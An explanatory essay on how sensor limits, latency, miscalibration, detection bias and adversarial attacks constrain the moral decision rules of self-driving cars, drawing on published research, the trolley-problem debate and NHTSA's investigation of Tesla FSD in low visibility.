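# How limited sensors and missing information constrain moral decisions by machines in critical situations

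## What a machine has to know before it can apply a moral rule

Self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and rescue robots can injure or kill people, and their designers want them to respect moral limits. To apply a limit such as "do not endanger a person", a machine has to rely on camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements, which leave out a great deal and are sometimes wrong. Engineers working on this problem study how software should act on uncertain data, while philosophers ask whether moral principles still determine what to do when the facts are only probable.

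Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) along a town street on a wet evening. There is a dark upright shape in its lane, 30 metres ahead. The shape may be a person in a raincoat, a bin bag on a barrier, or the reflection of a shop sign in standing water. The car has one passenger, and another car is following close behind. Spray hides part of the oncoming lane, and a few people are walking on the pavement.

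Suppose the designers have given the car the rule "avoid hitting a person, unless that endangers more people". To apply it, the car must first determine whether the shape is a person. For the "unless" clause, it must count the other people who could be endangered: those on the pavement, the passenger, anyone in the following car and anyone behind the spray. It must predict where each of them will be over the next two or three seconds, since someone on the kerb now may be in the road when the car gets there. It must also predict the effects of its own manoeuvres. Hard braking may cause the following car to hit it from behind. A swerve may avoid the shape but hit a cyclist behind the spray, or turn into a skid.

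A machine also needs a threshold for how large a chance of injury counts as "endangering" someone, and a perfect sensor would not supply it. *Factual uncertainty* is not knowing what is the case or what an action will cause, while *moral uncertainty* is not knowing which moral principle is right. A designer could be sure that only the number of lives matters and still not know whether a detected shape is a person. Another could have a complete description of the street but no settled view on whether the car owes its passenger more than it owes a stranger.

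### From a sensor reading to a moving car

Conventional driving software works in steps. The sensors deliver numbers: brightness from cameras, distances from lidar (a scanner that times reflected laser pulses), and distances and speeds from radar. Software groups these into objects and labels each one, for example as "pedestrian, 60%". Tracking matches each object from one frame to the next and calculates its speed from its successive positions. Prediction extends each track a few seconds ahead, often as several possible paths, each with a probability. A planner compares manoeuvres against those paths and picks a manoeuvre, which a controller converts into brake pressure and steering angle.

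*The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences* (Héder, 2020) describes a feedback loop in which the system repeatedly acts, reassesses the situation and corrects itself, because nobody can calculate the exact braking distance beforehand.

The *perception system* consists of the sensors and the software that turns their signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. In a design that plans from this list, the planner has little other information. A *miss* is a real person or object that the perception system does not report, or reports as something harmless. A *false alarm* is a reported hazard that does not exist. A confidence figure beside a label, such as "60%", is useful only with good *calibration*, which means that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Of all the objects labeled "pedestrian" with 60% confidence, about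 60 in 100 should be pedestrians.

*Latency* is the delay between an event and the machine's response to it. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures it from sensor input to actuator output, including the time data take to travel between programs, which can be longer than the computing time. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed the open-source driving software Autoware on a full-size vehicle. Their figures appear below, with the distance a car travels at 50 km/h in the average time measured.

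| Stage | Mean | 99th percentile | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 158 ms | 1.3 m |
| Locating the car itself | 31 ms | 91 ms | 0.4 m |
| Perception | 281 ms | 521 ms | 3.9 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 267 ms | 1.7 m |
| Total | 522 ms | 1,037 ms | 7.2 m |

Passing messages between programs took 369 of the 522 ms, and He and Shi estimate that a faster method would reduce the mean to 290 ms. The 1,037 ms figure is pessimistic because it adds up the 99th percentiles of the four stages, which assumes that all four are slow in the same cycle. However, the timings leave out capturing the sensor data and moving the brakes. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) gives about 200 ms for the braking step.

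On the wet street these delays matter a lot. Suppose the tyres can take 5 metres per second off the car's speed every second, and the software labels the shape correctly at the first attempt. The car covers 7.2 m while the software runs, 2.8 m while the brakes come on and 19.3 m while it slows down. It stops after about 29 m, just short of the shape. If all four stages are slow at once, the car is still doing about 29 km/h at the 30-metre mark. If the timing is normal but the tyres manage only 4 metres per second every second, it gets there at about 21 km/h. The software has no way to tell in advance which of these cases it is in. (Human drivers are no quicker to react. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), which reports 277 ms for the software of a student racing car, puts typical human reactions at the wheel at 600 to 700 ms.)

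Newer systems replace most of the chain with one neural network that turns camera images into a planned path, and many of these are slower. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed a range of them on a workstation graphics card. Compact networks took 63 to 85 ms to produce a plan, while those built on vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text, took between half a second and four seconds. When the researchers gave a leading model less time than it needed to compute a plan, it collided on 80 to 90% of routes in a driving simulator.

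Faster computers can reduce delay, but they cannot supply facts that the sensors never captured. Huang and colleagues point out that more training on data from the same sensors cannot supply them either. They prove that no method of choosing actions from degraded sensor data can beat the best method of choosing from the full data. In practice, the limitation matters most when software cannot infer the missing fact from the data it has. Software can estimate distance from a single camera image, but it cannot infer that a car is approaching from the side, outside the camera's view. It may also be unable to infer that there are people behind the spray.

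### Knowing the state, or having only a belief about it

Engineers often write the planner's problem down as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. When the machine takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′, s, a), which depends only on the current state and the action. Each step brings a reward r(s, a), which the designers set to be negative for a collision and slightly positive for progress. A solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives for every state the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In an MDP the machine observes the current state exactly, as a chess program does, and is uncertain only about what happens next.

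A car cannot observe the full state of the world around it. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the machine receives observations instead of the state, and an observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to such problems in artificial intelligence. The machine has a *belief state*, which is the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world given what it has sensed. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) writes this as a function b that assigns each state s a probability b(s). The policy then maps each belief state to an action.

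*Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) describes a small example in which the state holds the car's position, orientation and speed, and the pedestrian's position, speed and goal. The car can accelerate, keep its speed or decelerate. No sensor measures the pedestrian's goal, so the software has to infer it from the way the pedestrian moves.

It does so with Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after an observation. For the shape on the wet street, after a report from the labelling software:

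P(person | report) = P(report | person) × P(person) ÷ [P(report | person) × P(person) + P(report | no person) × P(no person)]

Suppose the belief state starts with a 20% probability of a person, and that in rain and darkness the software reports "pedestrian" for 80% of real people and 10% of things that are not people. (These numbers are made up for the arithmetic.) If the software reports "pedestrian", the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.16 ÷ 0.24, which is about 67%. There is still a one-in-three chance that nobody is there. If it reports no pedestrian, the probability falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5%, which is still too uncertain to count as knowing that the road is clear.

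A second "pedestrian" report a tenth of a second later would raise the 67% to 94%, but only if the errors in the two frames are independent, and often they are not. If a reflection caused one false report, it will probably cause another. In that case 94% is far too high, and the belief state is badly calibrated even though the arithmetic is correct.

Finding the best policy for every possible belief is generally intractable, so designers use approximations. One of them, QMDP, assumes that the machine will see the true state perfectly from the next step on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) reports that this was enough to make its driving algorithm robust to uncertainty about the state, although the method overestimates how well things will go. QMDP also assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information, such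 as slowing down for a better look at the shape, because it assumes the machine is about to see everything anyway.

### Trolley problems as a picture of the street

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly focused on the *trolley problem*, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In this problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the car must either run over five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, an online survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had gathered more than 40 million answers to such choices by the time Héder wrote about it.

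In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Heather Roff, then a fellow of the Brookings Institution, argues that the trolley problem misdescribes the decisions a car faces. Sensors have limited range and fidelity, objects block the view of other objects, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the last reading. A car will therefore most likely use something like a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It makes a long series of choices based on probabilities, whereas the person at the tram switch makes one choice and knows for certain what will follow. On the wet street, the car can start braking now, then brake harder or release the brakes when the next frames give a better image.

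Roff's guess about the software doesn't fit many of the newer networks, which contain no explicit belief state. The argument still holds, because the input is incomplete and the outcome uncertain whatever the architecture.

She also argues that training cannot settle the dilemma. A learning system would have to practise it hundreds or thousands of times, with someone marking the right answer, but the right answer is what is in dispute: "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the uncertainty is moral.

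Héder notes that in the usual dilemmas only the car can act, while a real pedestrian may jump where the car is steering. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car that is 90% confident there is a pedestrian on the pavement, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70%, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. If the 70% assumes that she really is a pedestrian, the chance of someone running out is 63%, against a 2% chance of a vehicle in the blind spot. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how bad each collision would be, and somebody has to put a value on that.

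Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley problems even on the assumption that cars will never meet one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which physicists use to understand how pressure depends on temperature in real gases, although no real gas is ideal. Trolley cases hold everything else fixed to show which properties of an action affect whether it is permissible. Most people think that the driver of a runaway tram may steer it towards one person instead of five, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. In both cases one person dies instead of five, so the amount of harm cannot be all that matters.

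Keeling describes a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist. A car whose only goal was to minimise harm would have to ram the motorcyclist, but Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to just brake.

He then shows where such judgements enter a decision under uncertainty. Take two possible worlds, one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she does not. Each action has an outcome in each world. On the standard rule, the car should pick the action a with the highest value of

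cr(ω₁) × u(a in ω₁) + cr(ω₂) × u(a in ω₂)

where cr is the car's degree of belief in a world and u is the moral value of the outcome there. Sensors and prediction supply cr. Trolley cases help to settle u, which has the same job as the reward in a POMDP, and until someone has settled u there is nothing to calculate.

Keeling concedes a good deal. Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley-style dilemma as input and return the permitted action, for instance by comparing everyone's chances of survival. He thinks one objection to these is decisive: a car may not even know how many people are involved. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects on similar grounds to using dilemmas to validate decision algorithms, which he thinks misunderstands the purpose of thought experiments. The philosopher Frances Kamm, a major contributor to the trolley literature,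 agrees that people misuse it. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports her view that philosophers designed the cases to bring out particular distinctions, with everyone at risk equally innocent, and that many of the car dilemmas do not address those concerns.

So the trolley case is of little use as a blueprint, and its better defenders do not want it as one. Roff calls for open scrutiny of the objectives and value functions that engineers give their systems, and Keeling would use trolley cases for that purpose. The remaining disagreement is about whether moral judgements about certain outcomes carry over to risks. Keeling has to assume that a distinction such as killing versus letting die, which matters when the outcome is certain, still matters when the outcome is a small probability. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016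 that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Philosophers still dispute how far a judgement about ramming a motorcyclist to save a crowd applies to braking in a way that adds a 2% chance of a rear-end collision.

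## How sensors and classifiers miss or mistake people

The probabilities that a planner weighs come from sensor readings. Most self-driving cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, which detect light, laser pulses and radio waves. Each type of sensor misses people in different conditions, and the software that labels the readings adds its own errors.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much visible light falls on each point of its chip. The image has enough colour and detail for software to distinguish a person from a bin bag, but it contains no distances, so the software has to estimate them. A camera also needs light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. At night, a person in dark clothes reflects so little light that random noise in the chip can hide them. When the sun is low, part of the chip reaches its maximum value, and everything in that part of the image comes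 out white.

A camera captures less detail of people who are farther away. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view, an adult 1.7 metres tall takes up about 94 pixels from head to foot at 30 metres, and 28 at 100 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall takes up 61 pixels at 30 metres, the same as an adult 46 metres away.

Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of infrared light. A pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to travel to an object 30 metres away and back, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, but it measures only at separate points. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 39 of them hit an adult half a metre wide at 30 metres. At 100 metres, only three or four do, which is hardly enough to tell a person from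 a post.

Fog weakens each lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility as, roughly, the distance over which fog cuts a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and fog affects infrared about as much as visible light. Then 17% of a pulse survives the round trip to an object 30 metres away, and less than 3% to one 60 metres away. The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists the combined effects of fog, rain and snow as a weaker signal, clutter from particles in the air and fewer points on each object.

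Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. It also measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo. It is much worse at measuring direction. Its beam width depends on the wavelength divided by the antenna width, so a 10-centimetre antenna can separate objects only if they are about 2.2 degrees apart, or 1.2 metres apart at a distance of 30 metres. The echo from a person standing beside a parked car may therefore merge into the car's much stronger echo. Radar software also often discards echoes from stationary objects, because barriers, bridges and manhole covers produce so many of them, and it can therefore miss a person who is standing still.

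None of the three sensors can reliably detect what is behind a parked van, so some planners slow the vehicle in case someone is there.

### Losses at night and in bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested five *detectors*, programs that find and label objects in sensor data, in conditions they had not been trained on. The researchers trained the detectors on 12,424 camera images of clear days, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored each detector by average precision, which combines how many real objects it finds with how many of its reports are correct. A report counts as correct if the label is right and the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together.

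At night, detection scores fell by up to 62.9% relative to clear days, so a score of 0.60 would drop to 0.22. False alarms and badly placed boxes also lower the score, so the drop doesn't show what share of people the detector missed. The weakest detector, DETR, kept an average of 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

Mahin and colleagues overstate their design when they describe it as isolating the effect of the environment. The clear images come from American cities and the others from Switzerland, so the streets and cameras changed along with the weather. Some of the counts are also very small. Buses lost the most accuracy, but the fog images contained only 23 of them. People were better represented, with 238 in fog and 829 at night. The study is best read as a test of detectors that never trained on bad weather. A company that trains on its own night-time recordings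 should do better, though the study doesn't measure by how much.

The evidence on lidar is more mixed. *RADE-Net* (2026), which presents a radar-only detector, reports that lidar and camera-lidar systems are the most accurate in normal weather but lose accuracy drastically in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The radar detector beat them in almost all the bad-weather categories, but it had trouble telling cars from buses and trucks because their radar echoes look alike. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, however, Yang and Bos (2026) found that lidar detection on two winter driving datasets improved as the snow got heavier. Falling snow added noise, but vehicles in the heavier-snow recordings returned many more points, which outweighed the noise. Yang and Bos suspect that a layer of snow makes a vehicle larger and scatters the laser light back more evenly than bare paint does.

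Their explanation is about snow lying on vehicles, so it gives little reassurance about detecting pedestrians. It does show how much an average for "snow" can mislead when something else varies with the weather. The radar results in *RADE-Net* are similarly odd, with all the radar-based detectors doing notably better in bad weather than in normal conditions. Fog doesn't improve a radar, so the bad-weather scenes were probably easier in some other way.

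### Combining sensors, and what to do when they disagree

*Sensor fusion* combines readings from several sensors into one description of the scene. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the detectors' lists of objects. In early fusion, one neural network receives the data from all the sensors and learns how to combine them. Late fusion is easier to inspect, but early fusion can detect a person whose traces in each sensor's data are too weak for a separate detector to report.

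The simplest late-fusion rules show the trade-off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera detector reports 80% of people and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where nobody is there, while a radar detector reports 70% of people and raises a false alarm in 20% of such cases. If their errors are independent, the rules give these results:

| Report a person if | People missed | False alarms |
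|---|---|---|
| the camera does | 20% | 10% |
| the radar does | 30% | 20% |
| either does | 6% | 28% |
| both do | 44% | 2% |

Bayes' rule does better than either extreme because it accounts for how reliable each sensor is. If the probability of a person again starts at 20%, it rises to about 88% when both sensors report one and to 43% when only the camera does.

The reliability figures must match the current conditions, however. Suppose glare cuts the camera's detection rate from 80% to 30%, and the radar reports a person but the camera doesn't. With the correct figure for glare, the probability of a person is about 40%. If the software still uses the clear-weather figure, it counts the missing camera detection as strong evidence that no one is there, and calculates 16%. A second sensor therefore helps much less if the software doesn't detect that the first one has degraded. Early fusion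 has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A network that always had good camera images in training may keep relying on the camera when the images are bad. Some newer systems estimate how uncertain each sensor is and weight the exchange of information accordingly. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* adds radar because robustness often remains limited when the lidar data are heavily corrupted.

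Fusion also takes time. A lidar that turns ten times a second needs 100 milliseconds for a full scan, while a camera may deliver a new image every 33 milliseconds. The software must either wait for the slowest sensor or calculate where everything has moved in the meantime. In 100 milliseconds a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, and the gap to an oncoming car at the same speed shrinks by 2.8 metres. If the software pairs a fresh image with a scan 100 milliseconds old and makes no correction, the oncoming car appears in two places more than half its length apart, and the software may list it as two cars.

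Many systems wait for several matching detections before they treat an object as real. Requiring three in a row at ten per second adds 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The wait is longer if the software keeps changing the object's label and starts again each time, as it did before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

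Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that disagreement between sensors is itself a danger, because the car can't determine which one is right. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras degrade and warn the driver. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, now uses only cameras and requires a human driver to supervise it.

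The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating that software since 17 October 2024. It opened the investigation after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In the worst of them, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that Tesla reported that crash to the regulator in June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation software the next day.

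By March 2026 NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In each of the other crashes NHTSA found in similar conditions, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have hidden more crashes.

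On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters reported that the investigation now covered 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which visibility conditions it cannot recognise at all. The agency requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate.

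Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not establish a crash rate, and NHTSA has published no comparison with human drivers dazzled by the same sun. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect that its view has degraded and to warn the driver appropriately, not that it lacks radar. A camera-only system could avoid this defect by recognising glare early and handing control to the driver in good time. Adding radar might not prevent it if the software didn't adjust how much it relied on the camera.

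In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla, among other things, what it did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. The same day, the agency closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

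### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Detectors can also be wrong about a single object with high confidence. A typical classifier gives each possible label a score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "pedestrian" scores 4, "cyclist" 1 and "bag" 0, the classifier gives "pedestrian" 94%.

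Training pushes these figures up. It rewards the network for putting more confidence in the right label even when that label already has the highest score, so a large network that has fitted its training images well becomes too confident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed that modern networks were often overconfident, and that dividing all the scores by one number, chosen on a separate set of labelled images, removed much of the problem. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the 94% to 74% and leaves "pedestrian" in first place.

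Unfamiliar objects are harder to deal with because the percentages must add up to 100 over the labels the network knows. The network has to label a person in a carnival costume or under a large sheet of cardboard as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a bag, and nothing in the calculation represents "unlike anything in training". An unusual input can also produce unusually large scores. If all three scores above double, the confidence in "pedestrian" rises from 94% to 99.7%, although the network has no more information about the object. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that for a common type of network, the confidence approaches 100% for almost any input far enough from the training data.

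Corrections made on familiar images don't solve this. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration got worse as test data moved away from the training data, and that good calibration on ordinary data did not guarantee good calibration on altered data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up better, but running several networks multiplies the computation, and the car is already short of time.

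The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort a detector's reports into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 reports average 90% confidence and 80% are right, while another 400 average 60% confidence and 55% are right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points. Mahin and colleagues used this measure in their weather tests and found the smallest error in the YOLO family of detectors, which are fast and widely used.

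Calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports, which is a serious gap for moral purposes. A detector could miss half the people on a dark street and still have a calibration error of zero, as long as its stated confidence about the rest matched how often it was right.

Confidence also matters because designers usually discard detections below some confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall. The table shows the share of pedestrians that four of the detectors missed at each threshold.

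| Detector | Any confidence | At least 25% | At least 50% | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

With ALFNet, more than half of all the pedestrians were people whom the detector had found but with a confidence below 75%. The same threshold costs Cascade R-CNN about a tenth of them. A rule such as "brake if the confidence is at least 75%" therefore gives very different protection depending on the detector behind it. (Accepting every report isn't a solution, because the low-confidence ones include many false alarms, which the table leaves out.)

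### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses, for example 95%. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated.

Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each object, needs labelled examples that were not used in training. Suppose there are 999. For each one, the designer subtracts the classifier's confidence in the true label from 1. This error score is near 0 if the classifier was confident and right, and near 1 if it gave the true label almost no chance. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the cut-off q. For a new object, the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least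 1 − q.

If q is 0.88, every label with at least 12% confidence goes into the set. For the dark shape on the wet street, the classifier might give pedestrian 60%, bag 25%, reflection 13% and cyclist 2%. The set is then {pedestrian, bag, reflection}, which shows the planner that it can't yet rule out either a person or an empty road. In clear daylight, the set might contain only "pedestrian".

The proof starts by ranking the new object's error score together with the other 999, from lowest to highest. If the new object is the same kind of case as the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, and whenever it is, the true label is in the set. In general, with n examples and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

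The guarantee holds only if the new example is "the same kind of case" as the old ones. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the old examples and the new one are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Driving often violates this condition. Examples from dry days give little information about a foggy night. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from three streets contain much less information than 999 separate scenes. Researchers have extended the method to changed conditions by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new situation. To keep the guarantee, however, they need to know how much the frequency of each kind of scene has changed, and a car entering unexpected fog doesn't have that information.

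Two further limits remain even when the condition holds. The method assigns sets of labels only to objects that a detector has already found, so a person the detector missed gets none. The 95% is also an average over everybody. If 5% of pedestrians are children, the sets could contain the right label for 96.3% of adults and only 70% of children and still average 95%. Designers can set a separate cut-off for each group, but they need enough labelled examples of each one. When a group isn't one of the labels, the car also has to identify who belongs to it.

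### Whether detectors miss children and darker-skinned people more often

Pedestrian detection accuracy differs between groups, although the evidence is much firmer for age than for skin colour. Li and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and reported that accuracy was about 20% higher for adults than for children and 7.5% higher for people with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. The study became widely known for the skin-colour figure, but the summary of the later published version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, mentions no such gap, while again reporting one of about 20% for children.

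*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study by Brandao, which found that detectors from before the deep learning era also missed children more often than adults, and women slightly more often than men. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a test in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. At that ratio, a detector that misses 10% of adults would miss 13 to 14% of children.

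Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, so lower precision isn't the same as missing more people. They also mention a recent study that found stronger biases at night, but it had fewer than 5,000 labelled pedestrians per dataset. A gap that appears mainly in the dark is physically plausible, because a camera needs contrast between a person and the background, but clothing covers most of the body and also greatly affects contrast.

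Part of the age gap probably comes from size. A child takes up fewer pixels in an image than an adult at the same distance, and detectors miss small objects more often. The gap is still dangerous, because a car that detects a child later has less room to brake. Training on more images of children may help, but a child will still take up fewer pixels than an adult.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied differences in pose and visibility that earlier tests had ignored. Detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, had straight arms or were seen from the side. People crossing the road in front of a car are typically seen from the side, and people standing still typically have their legs together. Hidden feet raised miss rates far more than hidden faces did. For the detector ALFNet, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 30 percentage points, and a hidden nose by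 about 4. A low wall or the bonnet of a parked car can hide a person's ankles while leaving the face in full view.

All of these tests used research detectors on single camera images. A commercial car can use many frames to detect a person, and often has lidar or radar, which don't need contrast between skin and background. The gaps could be smaller in such cars, but manufacturers don't publish miss rates by age or skin colour.

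### Deliberate deception

Weather and poor training data cause unintended errors. An attacker makes a classifier's probabilities even less reliable than fog does, because the attacker chooses which errors occur.

On the wet street, one "pedestrian" report raised the probability of a person from 20% to 67%, because the software assumed that only 10% of other things trigger such a report. That 10% comes from ordinary traffic, where bin bags and reflections resemble people by accident. If somebody puts up a picture designed to look like a person to the detector, it might produce a "pedestrian" report 80% of the time, as often as a real person does. The report would then be equally likely whether or not a person was there, so the correct probability would still be 20%. A second report would raise the software's figure to 94%, but the correct probability would not change. Conformal prediction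 also fails here, because an object built to fool the classifier isn't the same kind of case as the examples used to set the cut-off.

Researchers have deliberately deceived both image classifiers and systems that combine sensors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier they targeted mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed solid objects shaped so that systems combining camera and lidar data failed to detect them, with a success rate above 90%. A single object can fool both sensors because its shape affects both. This matters because combining sensors is a common defence against deception, based on the theory that fooling two at once is much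 harder than fooling one.

People can use false objects to exploit a car's caution. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected the image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. The car did what a rule such as "always brake for a person" requires. Anyone who knows the rule can use it to stop a car, or to make it brake hard in front of the vehicle behind. They don't need technical skill to do this. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people who know a car will always yield can step into the road whenever they like. In that case the car perceives the person correctly, so better sensors would not help.

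A designer can't remove this weakness by making the car brake only some of the time, because it would then sometimes hit real people. The remaining option is to get better at recognising fakes. Nassi and colleagues built a filter of four small networks that assess an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. In their tests it separated phantoms from real objects with a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. A test with no errors doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero, since even 3,000 trials without an error are compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. Dismissing a real person as a phantom is also the worse error, because it may kill them, while accepting a phantom usually means a needless stop.

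Lidar makers have begun to randomize the timing of laser pulses so that attackers can't easily time false echoes to match. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and found that random timing makes it harder to insert false objects. But they also found a way to make real objects disappear from the lidar's view that works despite random timing.

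Storing detected signs in memory is another defence against attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to fool the system in every frame until the car has passed. The same memory makes a false sign more effective, since the system needs to detect it only once.

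## Morally relevant facts that sensors do not measure

Even a detector that never missed anyone would not measure many of the facts that moral rules refer to. Sensors measure some facts directly, such as how far away a person is or how fast a car is approaching. Software has to infer other facts, such as age and injury, from people's appearance. Fault, consent and intention depend on what happened earlier, what the law says or what someone has in mind, so two street scenes that produce identical images can differ in all three.

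Better equipment helps with some of these facts more than others. A better lidar measures distance more accurately, but a sharper camera improves estimates of age only up to a point, because some 70-year-olds look 55. No camera can show whether a pedestrian agreed to take part in a road test, so the machine needs a record, a message from somebody or an answer from the pedestrian to find out.

| Moral principle | Facts it needs | How a machine could get them |
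|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | How many people each action endangers | Measurement, if everyone is in view |
| Minimise total harm | Impact speed, and each person's chance of surviving | Measurement for speed, appearance for survival |
| Give vulnerable people extra protection | Who is a child, frail or disabled | Appearance |
| Put the risk on whoever is at fault | Who broke which rule, and whether they had an excuse | History and law |
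| Respect consent | Who agreed to which risk | History |
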